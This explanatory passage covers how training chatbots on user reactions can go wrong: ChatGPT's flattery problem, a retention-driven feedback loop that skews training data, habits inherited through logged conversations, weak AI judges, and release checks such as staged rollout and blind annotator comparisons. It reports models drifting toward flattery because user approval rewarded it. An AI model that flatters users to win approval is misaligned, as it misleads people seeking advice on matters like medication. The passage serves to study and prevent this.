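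The failure was more serious because people had changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that they had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery that would only annoy someone formatting a table can harm someone deciding whether to stop taking medication.

### The loop between the model and its traffic

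Training on users' reactions also changes the traffic that later reactions come from. If an update pleases some users more than others, those users are more likely to stay, so their requests and reactions make up more of the next batch of data. Training on that batch then favors them further.

Suppose companionship users are 20% of a chatbot's users and react three times as often as everyone else, so they supply 43% of reactions. After each update, 90% of them stay, but only 80% of the others do. If no one new joins, after five updates they are 31% of users and supply 57% of reactions. Most of the training signal then comes from a minority of users, and this shift could be mistaken for a change in users' standards.

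There is evidence for separate steps of this loop. In Han and colleagues' test, training for hearts raised the rate of hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which resembled the uses that had supplied many of the hearts in the training data. Adding image generation to Meta's social characters raised engagement breadth by 1.7%, so product changes can affect how often people come back. But the published accounts from Meta, Cursor and OpenAI don't follow the same users through the whole loop, so the loop's strength is unknown.

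A model's habits can also pass to the next version by a shorter route, through the text of logged conversations. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before their reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained imitated earlier versions' replies in its training prompts. Meta now removes such habits from its prompts before training.

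To measure how updates affect who stays and what they ask, a developer could keep a small random group of users on an older version for several months and compare them with everyone else. Weighting each account equally would limit the influence of heavy users. Neither step would capture the opinions of people who have already left, so the developer would need to survey some of them.

### Checks before release

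Comparisons by paid annotators give the developer a measure that doesn't depend on users' reactions. Meta still uses trained annotators' preferences as the main reward for its characters, with users' reactions as a supplement. Before a release, annotators can compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Their instructions should cover faults that users may enjoy, such as flattery.

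An AI judge is a risky substitute for users' reactions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault, a strong AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, counting ties as failures.

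These figures are uncertain because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic labels of which real faults were fixed (Cohen's kappa was 0.24). Agreement was much better when the researchers planted known errors (0.81), but even then the judge preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of cases for the larger model. The bias could also explain some of the earlier disappointing results, since an AI judge may miss improvements that came from users' corrections.

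**Staged release** limits how many people a bad update reaches. Meta typically gives the new version to 10% of traffic for a week and compares it with another 10% on the current version. Cursor runs automated tests before releasing each version of Composer, and OpenAI said it would add an optional early trial for some releases. Small trials can't measure rare reactions well. If each group has 100,000 messages and users give hearts to 0.1% of them, a 10% improvement would mean 110 hearts instead of 100, which is well within random variation. Han and colleagues used a million messages per group, and the 9.7% increase they found was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). A week is also too short to show whether people come to regret the advice they liked.

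**Agreement between several signals** helps only if the signals have different weaknesses. Flattery could increase both thumbs up and continued conversation, so their agreement would prove little. A test of factual accuracy, paid comparisons and expert testers' judgment would each be more likely to reveal the problem. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to approve a release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high, which would reduce the reward for an unnecessary goodbye.

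Developers also have to decide in advance what to do when checks give conflicting results. In April 2025, OpenAI gave favorable user data more weight than its testers' doubts. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence for them is only qualitative and tests on users look good.
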